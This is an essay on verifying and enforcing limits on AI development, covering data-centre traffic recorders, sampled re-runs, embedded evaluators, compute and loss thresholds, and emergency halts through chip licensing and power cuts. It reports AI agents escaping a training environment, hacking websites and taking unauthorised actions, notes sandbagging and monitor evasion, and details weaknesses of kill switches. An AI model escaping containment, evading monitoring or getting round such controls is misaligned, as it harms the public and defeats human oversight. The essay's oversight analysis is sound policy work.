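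States can use satellites and intelligence services to track another country's investment in power stations and large computing sites without its permission. But according to Harack and colleagues, these methods show only roughly what a state is doing, because outsiders have no reliable knowledge of the computations inside those sites.

Inspectors could mostly ignore small sites today, saving a great deal of time, because large training runs take place in a few large data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that a ban on such runs could push violators towards distributed training at many small sites. Each improvement in distributed training would then make inspection more expensive, even though the inspection procedure would stay the same.

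### Records of network traffic

Traffic records are a way to judge what a group of chips is doing without reading its code. A recorder on the cables notes how much data passes and when. Heavy, regular traffic between chips suggests training, because chips that only run models for customers send each other much less data.

Scher and Thiergart suggest going further and restricting the traffic by placing slow links between groups of chips. They think the data-centre owner could install these with minor modifications to existing equipment, and that the verifier would need to see the cables but not the software. They consider this an especially promising method for classifying work.

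Network traffic is weaker evidence of reinforcement learning than of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so the chips spend much of their time generating text, just as they do when they serve customers. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pretraining in 2024 and wrote that future agreements might have to cover later stages of training or inference. That already seems necessary, because so much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

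### Re-running a sample of declared work

A stronger test is to repeat some of the declared work and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart trace this idea to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 work and to research by Baker and colleagues.

1. The owner and the verifier inspect a set of recorders together and install them on the cables into and out of each group of chips.
2. The recorder turns each block of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The verifier receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
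3. The owner declares what work each block belonged to, including the program, the starting weights, the inputs and the result.
4. Once the declarations are final, the verifier picks some of the records at random.
5. The owner delivers the full data for those records to a facility that both sides trust. The facility hashes the data again, and a match shows that the owner has delivered what the recorder saw.
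6. The facility repeats the declared computation, compares the result with the recorded one and tells the verifier only whether they agree.

The verifier already holds the hashes when the sample is drawn, so the owner cannot replace the selected records with more favorable ones. The Trilateral Initiative's engineers faced a similar secrecy problem with plutonium components. In both their solution and this one, the verifier sees a result but not the secret information behind it.

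Comparing results is hard because chips round numbers slightly, so the same additions in a different order can give answers that differ in the last decimal places. The facility must either reproduce the original order on the same type of chip or accept small differences, up to a limit the two sides would have to agree on in advance.

The trusted facility is the hardest part of the scheme. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order", because each side must believe the other has not tampered with the equipment and that no secrets can leak. Harack and colleagues think it is possible within a few years. Their version combines a data centre that both sides have verified, perhaps on neutral ground, with simple verification hardware in every data centre the agreement covers.

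#### How many samples are enough

If a fraction f of the records is false, a single random draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The chance that n draws all miss them is that number multiplied by itself n times, so the probability P of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 1% of the records are false and the verifier samples 300. Then P = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

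The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 draws work as well with ten million records as with a hundred thousand. The verifier needs a larger sample when the violation makes up a smaller share of the records. A data centre with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, and a secret run on 10,000 of them for 100 days would use 24 million chip-hours, or about 2.7% of the total. The verifier could find it with 95% probability by checking 108 records. If the same run were hidden among ten such data centres, it would make up only 0.27% of the records, and the verifier would need to check about 1,100.

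If each record covers an hour's work by 128 chips, re-running even 1,100 of them takes about 141,000 chip-hours, less than 0.002% of what the ten centres supply in a year. Nearly all of the scheme's cost comes from the recorders and the trusted facility.

The formula holds only if the sample is random and every record represents an equal share of the work. It also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, the chance of detection in the first example would drop from 95% to 78%. Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match, a sample of 300 would contain at least one mismatch 26% of the time, so a single mismatch should lead to questions and further samples before anyone makes an accusation.

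The most important assumption is that the records cover everything the chips did. A re-run cannot reveal work on chips without a recorder, so the 95% applies only to declared chips. The registry and the inspections have to cover undeclared chips.

### Checks built into chips

A device attached to each chip could do some of this work without a separate facility. The tamper-resistant processor that Scher and Thiergart found promising belongs to a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips that chip may exchange data with. It could compare a snapshot with the declared work and report only that they match. A sealed enclosure destroys the chip if it senses tampering. (The same kind of hardware might also let someone disable chips remotely.)

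The estimate of less than two years for design and testing applies to one version that owners could fit to chips they already have. Retrofitting matters because a device built only into new chips would leave existing chips unchecked until they wore out.

Some existing hardware could do part of this monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing, a protected mode in which Nvidia's AI chips can run an agreed program on private data, to confirm that an evaluator is testing the same model the developer trained or released. But they doubted that the chips of 2024 could withstand attacks by a determined state.

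Cryptography may eventually make it unnecessary to trust the hardware. On 2 November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and several universities described a prototype called FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). A provider commits to a particular model, and the system produces a mathematical proof that this model gave a particular response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If that is all computing cost, proving a random 1% of responses would nearly double a provider's computing bill, which might be acceptable for a few sensitive uses. The proofs cover only the running of a finished model, so they could not show that a developer had stopped training a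 new one.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access. By asking people and reading internal documents, the evaluator can find out whether staff have ignored a safety warning, which no device on a cable can show. This mechanism also needs the least engineering.

Anthropic publicly committed to embedded evaluators when it published its metrics on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the publication on 17 September. Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the metrics.

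#### METR at Anthropic

The best evidence of how this works in practice comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August, five weeks before Wheatley's article, until 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

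This was far more than an outside tester normally gets. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, a questionnaire, one staff interview and 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary.

METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

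The estimate relied heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

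Outsiders can check little of this. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so readers with full access might have interpreted it differently than METR did.

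The access revealed information that the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company admitted the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

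METR's stay at Anthropic is a promising trial of embedded evaluation, but a treaty would need more. The trial involved only one company, which took part willingly and decided what the public could read. A rival government would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence, or demand the unredacted report, which Anthropic would presumably resist giving to a competitor's government. Anthropic might be more willing to share it first with a domestic regulator bound by confidentiality.

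METR's stay was also temporary. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's December data includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above the best model the company had released. METR's assessment had ended by then, but an evaluator with lasting access could have followed that model from the start.

### The dispute over what to measure

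All of these mechanisms can accurately measure the wrong quantity. Researchers disagree about whether limits on AI should refer to training compute, pretraining loss or the finished model's capabilities.

#### Compute

Compute is the easiest to verify, because it follows from things that inspectors can count:

compute = number of chips × time × operations per second

An Nvidia H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Developers also have to commit the chips before training starts, so a verifier can spot a large run in its early stages.

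Recent evidence suggests that training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute used for the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations.

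If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could do with 10^26 operations what previously took 9 × 10^26. The limit would have to fall ninefold to remain as strict, and smaller forbidden runs are harder to find. In the sampling example, detecting a run one-ninth the size would take about nine times as many samples. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart named algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties for verification, and McCandlish's statement suggests that their concern was justified.

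Compute still matters because companies also use it to test ideas for improving algorithms. A limit on total research compute could therefore slow progress even where a limit on single training runs would not. Anthropic's third metric, on how compute is allocated, would help verify such a limit.

#### Pachocki's proposed limits on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a measure closer to what a model has learned. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that later techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

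For each token, a word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability p to the one that really comes next. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the loss L on another scale, as e^L when the logarithms are natural. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

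Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements, and published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 as a first step towards them. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

The data suggests such limits would soon matter. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the change might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested its models on only a small amount of data.

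#### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but had three objections to loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The OpenAI models that Kaplan used as examples show an even larger gap, in figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

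| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model by 12 points.

His second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Choices about training and the test format affect the loss, so a limit would be easy to avoid. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this concern. They think competent auditors who read the training code and data would catch blatant cases, but that it may be unclear in other cases what counts as gaming.

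The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), his evidence is that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that there are signs faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI development more dangerous without slowing it.

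Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki himself named, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of progress outside pretraining. Each company currently tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set.

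Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while a limit on loss was in force, so capabilities could jump when it ended or when a company broke it. Lorica (2026) makes a similar point in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* about how companies might use the time. Larsen and colleagues would still support the limit, because even a temporary delay gives more time and because other rules could follow once companies had accepted the first one. They would much prefer a version that also restricted work on pretraining algorithms.

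#### Capability

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as one measure and adding three others: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These three are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. For example, METR's range for a single company was 1.1 to 2.9. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to assess. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", when a model does worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems of evaluation.

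Capability scores also arrive late. A verifier can count chips before a training run begins, and a developer can forecast loss during the run, but nobody can test the finished model until training ends. By then, someone could copy the weights. A limit on capability therefore needs an earlier warning from one of the other measures, even if that warning is crude.

The choice of measure also determines which monitoring to build. Compute can be verified largely from outside the company, through registries, inspections and traffic records. To verify loss or capability, an embedded evaluator or a facility that both sides trust must test the model itself. Larsen and colleagues would want a reasonable third party to rule on whether a company had kept to a loss limit, and they note that Pachocki did not name one.

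## How a ready halt of AI training and use would work

Even good monitoring is of little use in an emergency if nobody can act on it quickly. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

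OpenAI responded by pausing more of its work, its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It had earlier paused some aspects of training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its own agents took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had previously said it would not need to pause if its staff followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). At the end of November, Anthropic also delayed training its latest model (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model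 over safety concerns*).

| When (2026) | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US government | Customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days until the order ended |
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models; research runs with risky tools | Two weeks for the training; some other work was still on hold on 18 August |
| Reported 1 September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Temporary |
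| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | Until fixes passed further tests |

These halts all worked through software and staff. A government that wanted more certainty could also cut a cluster's power or require chips that stop by themselves.

| Level | Who must act | Main loss | How to restart | How an outsider could confirm the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
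| Public access | The developer and every cloud company that sells the model | Customers' service | Reopen access | Send the model a request |
| Internal agents | Research and security staff | Unfinished tasks | Review each job separately | Check job lists, logs and cancelled passwords |
| Training run | Staff who control the run | Work since the last checkpoint | Load the checkpoint | Check traffic records and job lists |
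| Cluster power | The site operator | Everything on the same supply | Restore power and test the machines | Read the meters and seal the breakers |
| Chips | Whoever issues the licences | All work on those chips | Issue new licences | Watch a sample of chips after their licences expire |

### Closing public access

The best-documented halt is the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. An order that is hard to apply precisely can stop much more than its wording requires. This order also allowed Anthropic's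 American employees to keep using both models internally.

A developer closes access by setting its servers to refuse all requests for the model. Other companies that sell the model must do the same. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

Public records show roughly how long this took. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) dates Anthropic's suspension notice to 12.50 a.m. on 13 June, apparently in UTC, which is 8.50 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The programmer Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 at 9.01 p.m. His script sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model kept answering until just before 9.58 and returned an error at 9.59. His halt latency was therefore 4 hours and 38 minutes, and he had access for more than an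 hour after the notice was posted.

Anyone with an account can repeat this test, and a verifier could run it from several countries and through every cloud company that sells the model. An answer proves that access is still open, but a refusal is weaker evidence that access has ended, because the developer might still be serving favoured customers or offering the same model under another name.

Restarting was technically easy, since the weights were intact. The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Negotiation therefore seems to have taken most of the 18 days.

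### Ending internal agents' work

An AI agent working inside a developer can run code, hold passwords and start other programs, which may keep running after the model stops. Staff must find and end those programs and cancel the passwords. The agent may also have access to other companies' systems. The Hugging Face attack involved compromised accounts on four services, and switching off the model at OpenAI would not have secured any of those accounts.

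OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its first step after that attack was to pause frontier models in its research clusters only where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, which is sensible because researchers may need that work to decide when the rest can resume.

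OpenAI also introduced a rule for future alarms. Software examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. If it looks like a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, it can take an hour to pause the activity even when everything works, but uncertainty is enough reason to stop, so staff avoid a long argument about what the agent was doing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

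The alert on 20 September was well within OpenAI's target, and the delay came from the failed shutdown. In other cases the delay comes before anyone raises an alarm. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September. Halt latency is measured only from the order to stop, so a developer could have a very short halt latency and still act months too late.

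Outsiders cannot send an internal model a message to check whether it has been halted. An embedded evaluator could instead compare the developer's list of running jobs with its network logs and check that the cancelled passwords no longer work. The evaluator would need access to every research cluster, because staff could leave a copy of the model running on a cluster missing from the list.

### Saving and stopping a training run

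In an orderly stop, the training program finishes its current step, saves a checkpoint and releases the chips. This normally takes minutes. If staff instead kill the program immediately, and it saves a checkpoint every hour, they lose half an hour of training on average.

The urgency of a stop depends on the stage of training. A model in pretraining is only predicting text, so a few more minutes rarely matter. In reinforcement learning, the model may be running code and using tools, so it can do harm while the checkpoint saves. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's both applied to reinforcement learning.

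A checkpoint may also be worthless if training has taught the model to misbehave. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September and planned a new run with further alignment work, so the halt set the company back by much more than the time since the last save.

A company can also announce a pause while much of its work continues. During the summer OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. That may well be the most useful way to use a pause, but a rival government would want to know what counted as "smaller". In September the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so it would judge for itself whether it had met the condition.

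A rival could confirm a halt with the same cable recorders and sample checks proposed for routine verification. A sharp fall in traffic between chips would be good evidence that pretraining had stopped, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning had. The verifier could also hash the checkpoint when the run stopped and compare that with a hash of the file the developer loaded at the restart. A match would show that the developer had resumed from the same weights, but would not rule out that someone had trained another copy in the meantime.

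### Cutting power to a cluster

Cutting the power is a backup for when software controls fail or nobody trusts their operators. Staff have to open the circuit breakers between the chips and every source of power, because batteries and generators can keep a data centre running after it is disconnected from the grid. If there is time, they should first save the checkpoints and shut the machines down in order. The cooling and the inspectors' cameras should stay on a separate supply.

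Cutting power to a shared data centre also stops the work of other tenants, perhaps a hospital or a bank, unless their power is wired separately. Restarting after a power cut takes longer than loading a checkpoint in a running cluster, because engineers must test thousands of machines and replace any that fail.

An outsider can confirm a power cut more easily than any other kind of halt. Low power readings are good evidence that a large cluster is idle, although readings from a busy cluster are a poor guide to what it is doing. A cluster of 100,000 recent chips draws well over 100 megawatts with its cooling, and a supply of that size would be hard to hide. Inspectors could read every meter, seal the open breakers and return to check the seals. These checks would not detect copies of the weights at other sites.

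### Chips that need a renewed licence

All these methods need someone at the site to obey the order. With chip licensing, the chips instead stop unless an outside authority keeps giving permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing. When a chip has used up its licence, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

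A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The operator requests a licence for a particular chip. The request includes the chip's identity and a new random number, so that nobody can use an old licence again.
2. The authority decides whether the chip may continue and signs the licence with its private key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it.
4. The chip counts its operations and stops when it reaches the limit.

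To order a halt, the authority stops signing licences. The method is called offline licensing because the chip does not need a permanent internet connection, as people can carry the requests and licences in and out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as a pause button that governments or international bodies could use on chips already in service, and names forged licences as a key risk.

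Some existing chips might be able to do this. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that introducing it would take up to a year on chips with three fairly common security features. The chip must run only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has approved. It must also prevent a return to older versions, or the owner could reinstall one from before licensing. And it needs secure memory that keeps a record of used licences when the power is off. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 has all three. Attackers might still get round the check, but possibly only with expensive equipment, and they would have to succeed on thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

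#### How much computing remains after the order

The length of a licence largely determines the halt latency. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, that uses 40% of its capacity on average. These figures are illustrative. The cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

In the worst case, every chip received a new licence just before the authority stopped renewing them. If each licence lasts L seconds, the number of operations the owner can still perform is

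R = 4 × 10^19 × L

The draft agreement published by MIRI sets a threshold of 10^24 operations for a training run, so the last column compares the remaining computing with that threshold.

| Licence length | Operations still possible | Share of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24 times |
| One day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 times |
| One hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | About one-seventh |

With weekly licences, the owner could start a forbidden training run after the order to halt and have enough computing to complete it many times over. For this cluster, any licence longer than about seven hours would allow a run started from scratch to reach the forbidden size. If renewal dates were spread evenly through the week, the average chip would have half a week left on its licence, and the computing still available would fall only to 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

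Hourly licences are much safer but do not guarantee that a run stays below the line. A run that had already used 9 × 10^23 operations would cross it in another 42 minutes. A cluster ten times as large could do 1.4 × 10^24 operations in its last hour, so bigger clusters need shorter licences. If officials took two and a half hours to order the halt, as long as OpenAI's staff needed to stop the September run, the smaller cluster would perform another 3.6 × 10^23 operations before its licences began to run out.

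The calculation assumes that licences expire after a fixed time. A licence that limits only the number of operations doesn't limit how long the owner can take to use them. An owner with a week's allowance could make it last ten weeks by running the chips at a tenth of their normal speed. A good licence would therefore have both an operation limit and an expiry date, and the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back.

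Short licences also make accidental shutdowns more likely. A cluster of 100,000 chips with hourly licences would need 2.4 million renewals a day, and if the licensing service failed for more than an hour, the whole cluster would stop. With weekly licences, the cluster could survive a failure of a day or two if operators renewed well before the deadline. A regulator might reasonably require hourly licences for chips that can join a large training run and allow weekly ones for chips that can only serve users.

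#### Designs for new chips

A single lock in the firmware is an obvious point to attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up to the firmware design, proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each new AI chip, so that an attacker who got past one would still face the others. The design is meant to be much more secure, but it does not cover chips already in use.

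FlexHEG, the tamper-resistant processor proposed for monitoring chips, could also make a halt more selective. It could respond to an order to halt training by cutting the links between groups of chips, while letting each group keep running models for users. In an emergency, it could stop that use too.

These proposals are at different stages. The security features that firmware licensing needs are already in commercial chips, but the 2024 work was only an initial analysis of whether they would be enough. The embedded off-switch exists only as a design for future chips. For FlexHEG, Scher and Thiergart only estimated how long it would take to design and test a device. A government that wanted a halt capability in 2026 would have to rely mainly on software, staff and circuit breakers.

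### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Remote control of chips is also politically difficult, as Nvidia found in 2025. In July the United States allowed the company to resume sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no proof that anyone could do this to an H20.

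Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building any kill switches into chips, saying they would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding or wiping a lost phone.

The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it required a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad and a study of whether to add other security mechanisms later, but it did not require an off-switch. The prospect of location checks still led China's regulator to question a chip that had no such requirement.

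This is fairly strong evidence that buyers will distrust a switch controlled by a rival state. China also had a commercial motive, since doubts about the H20 helped its own chipmakers, and it is unclear from the dispute how much of the concern was sincere. But the dispute weakens the argument that firmware licensing might allow manufacturers to sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Some of those customers may prefer a slower chip that nobody abroad can turn off. An agreement in which China helped to control the switch might be more acceptable, although Chinese engineers would then want to inspect the design of an American chip for hidden switches.

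### Shared keys, graded steps and fallback services

A licensing system would be a very attractive target for attackers. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could issue licences for forbidden work, and anyone who kept the licensing service offline for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it.

The embedded off-switch design could require several parties to approve a licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough to renew it. If k of n key holders must sign each renewal, any n − k + 1 of them can force a halt by refusing. With five holders and four required signatures, any two can stop the chips. If only two signatures are required, it takes four holders to stop the chips, but two corrupt or careless holders can keep a forbidden run going. No choice of k makes both wrongful halts and wrongful renewals difficult, so the parties would have to decide which they most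 wanted to prevent.

The number of holders who must sign also affects reliability. If each of five holders were independently unavailable 1% of the time and all five had to sign, about one renewal attempt in 20 would fail. If any four were enough, about one in 1,000 would fail.

Graded steps reduce the damage from a mistaken halt. In July, for example, OpenAI stopped only the research runs with risky tools. The order suspending Fable 5 was much cruder. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Willison quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who objected that defenders rely on this ability to repair their software. If Anthropic and Moussouris were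 right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers and made defenders' work harder. A narrower first step might have been to restrict only cybersecurity requests while the government and Anthropic examined the evidence.

Customers also need a backup. When Willison's access ended, the error message included a suggestion to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which the order did not affect. But his request still failed, so any program that relied on Fable 5 would have stopped working until someone changed its settings or its own code switched models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows for connections to the suspended models and to consider disabling or rerouting them. A hospital or power company should do this check in advance and practise switching models.

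An older model is often the safest substitute. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and restored the previous version within days of the update's release. Switching to older models works less well if an order covers every frontier model at once, because the older models would need enough chips to serve everyone and may be unable to do some tasks.

### Weights that have left the building

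None of these methods recalls a copy of the weights. If a developer has published them, anyone may have a copy, and a thief can run stolen weights in a country that ignores the order. Even a cooperative developer may have copies in several countries, because it sells its models through cloud companies with data centres around the world. An order to halt should therefore list every copy the developer knows about and require each holder to delete it or lock it with an encryption key that someone else keeps.

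Licensed chips could make stray copies of a model harder to run, but the licence would have to apply to chips worldwide, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers that no treaty is likely to cover. A halt therefore works best before a model is released, while its weights are still in a few well-guarded places.

Halting a public AI service can achieve little once the model's weights have been published, as South Korea's experience with the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. In February 2025 the country's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about ten weeks over its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still download the company's published weights and run the model elsewhere.

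## Which comes first: capacity, domestic law or treaty

A government can build much of a halt capability by itself, but it needs a rival's consent to check the rival's data centres. It has to decide what to do until it gets that consent. It could build the tools first, sign a treaty first, or do both at once. It could also start by regulating its own companies, or promise limits that apply only once others accept them or some warning sign appears.

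### How long each order takes

Suppose engineers need three years to build verification and diplomats need 1.5 years to agree on a treaty. These numbers are illustrative, though three years is in line with what Harack and colleagues expected for checking the work of data centres. If building starts only at signature, the countries cannot verify the treaty until 4.5 years after talks open. If building starts two years before the talks, it finishes one year into them, and the countries can verify the treaty as soon as they sign it, 1.5 years after talks open.

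More generally, let N be the years of talks, B the years of building and H the head start that engineers have over diplomats. The wait from the opening of talks is

- N + B, if building starts at signature
- the larger of N and B − H, if it starts when talks open or earlier

| When building starts | Wait from the opening of talks | Time under a treaty nobody can verify | Total time from the first step |
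|---|---|---|---|
| At signature | 4.5 years | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| When talks open | 3 years | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 1.5 years before talks | 1.5 years | None | 3 years |
| 2 years before talks | 1.5 years | None | 3.5 years |
| 3 years before talks | 1.5 years | None | 4.5 years |

If diplomats wait until the equipment is finished before they negotiate, the process takes 4.5 years, the same as building after signature. Building and negotiating at the same time is what saves time. Early building helps most while governments are unwilling to talk, because those years would otherwise be unused.

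A head start of more than 1.5 years saves no further time in this example, but it protects against delays in building. If building took five years instead of three, a two-year head start would give a verifiable treaty three years after talks opened, compared with 6.5 years if building began after signature. Engineers who start early may build the wrong thing, perhaps by preparing to count chips when the treaty ends up limiting capability. If they had to redo a year's work after signature, the wait would rise from 1.5 years to 2.5, still two years shorter than if they had started building after signature.

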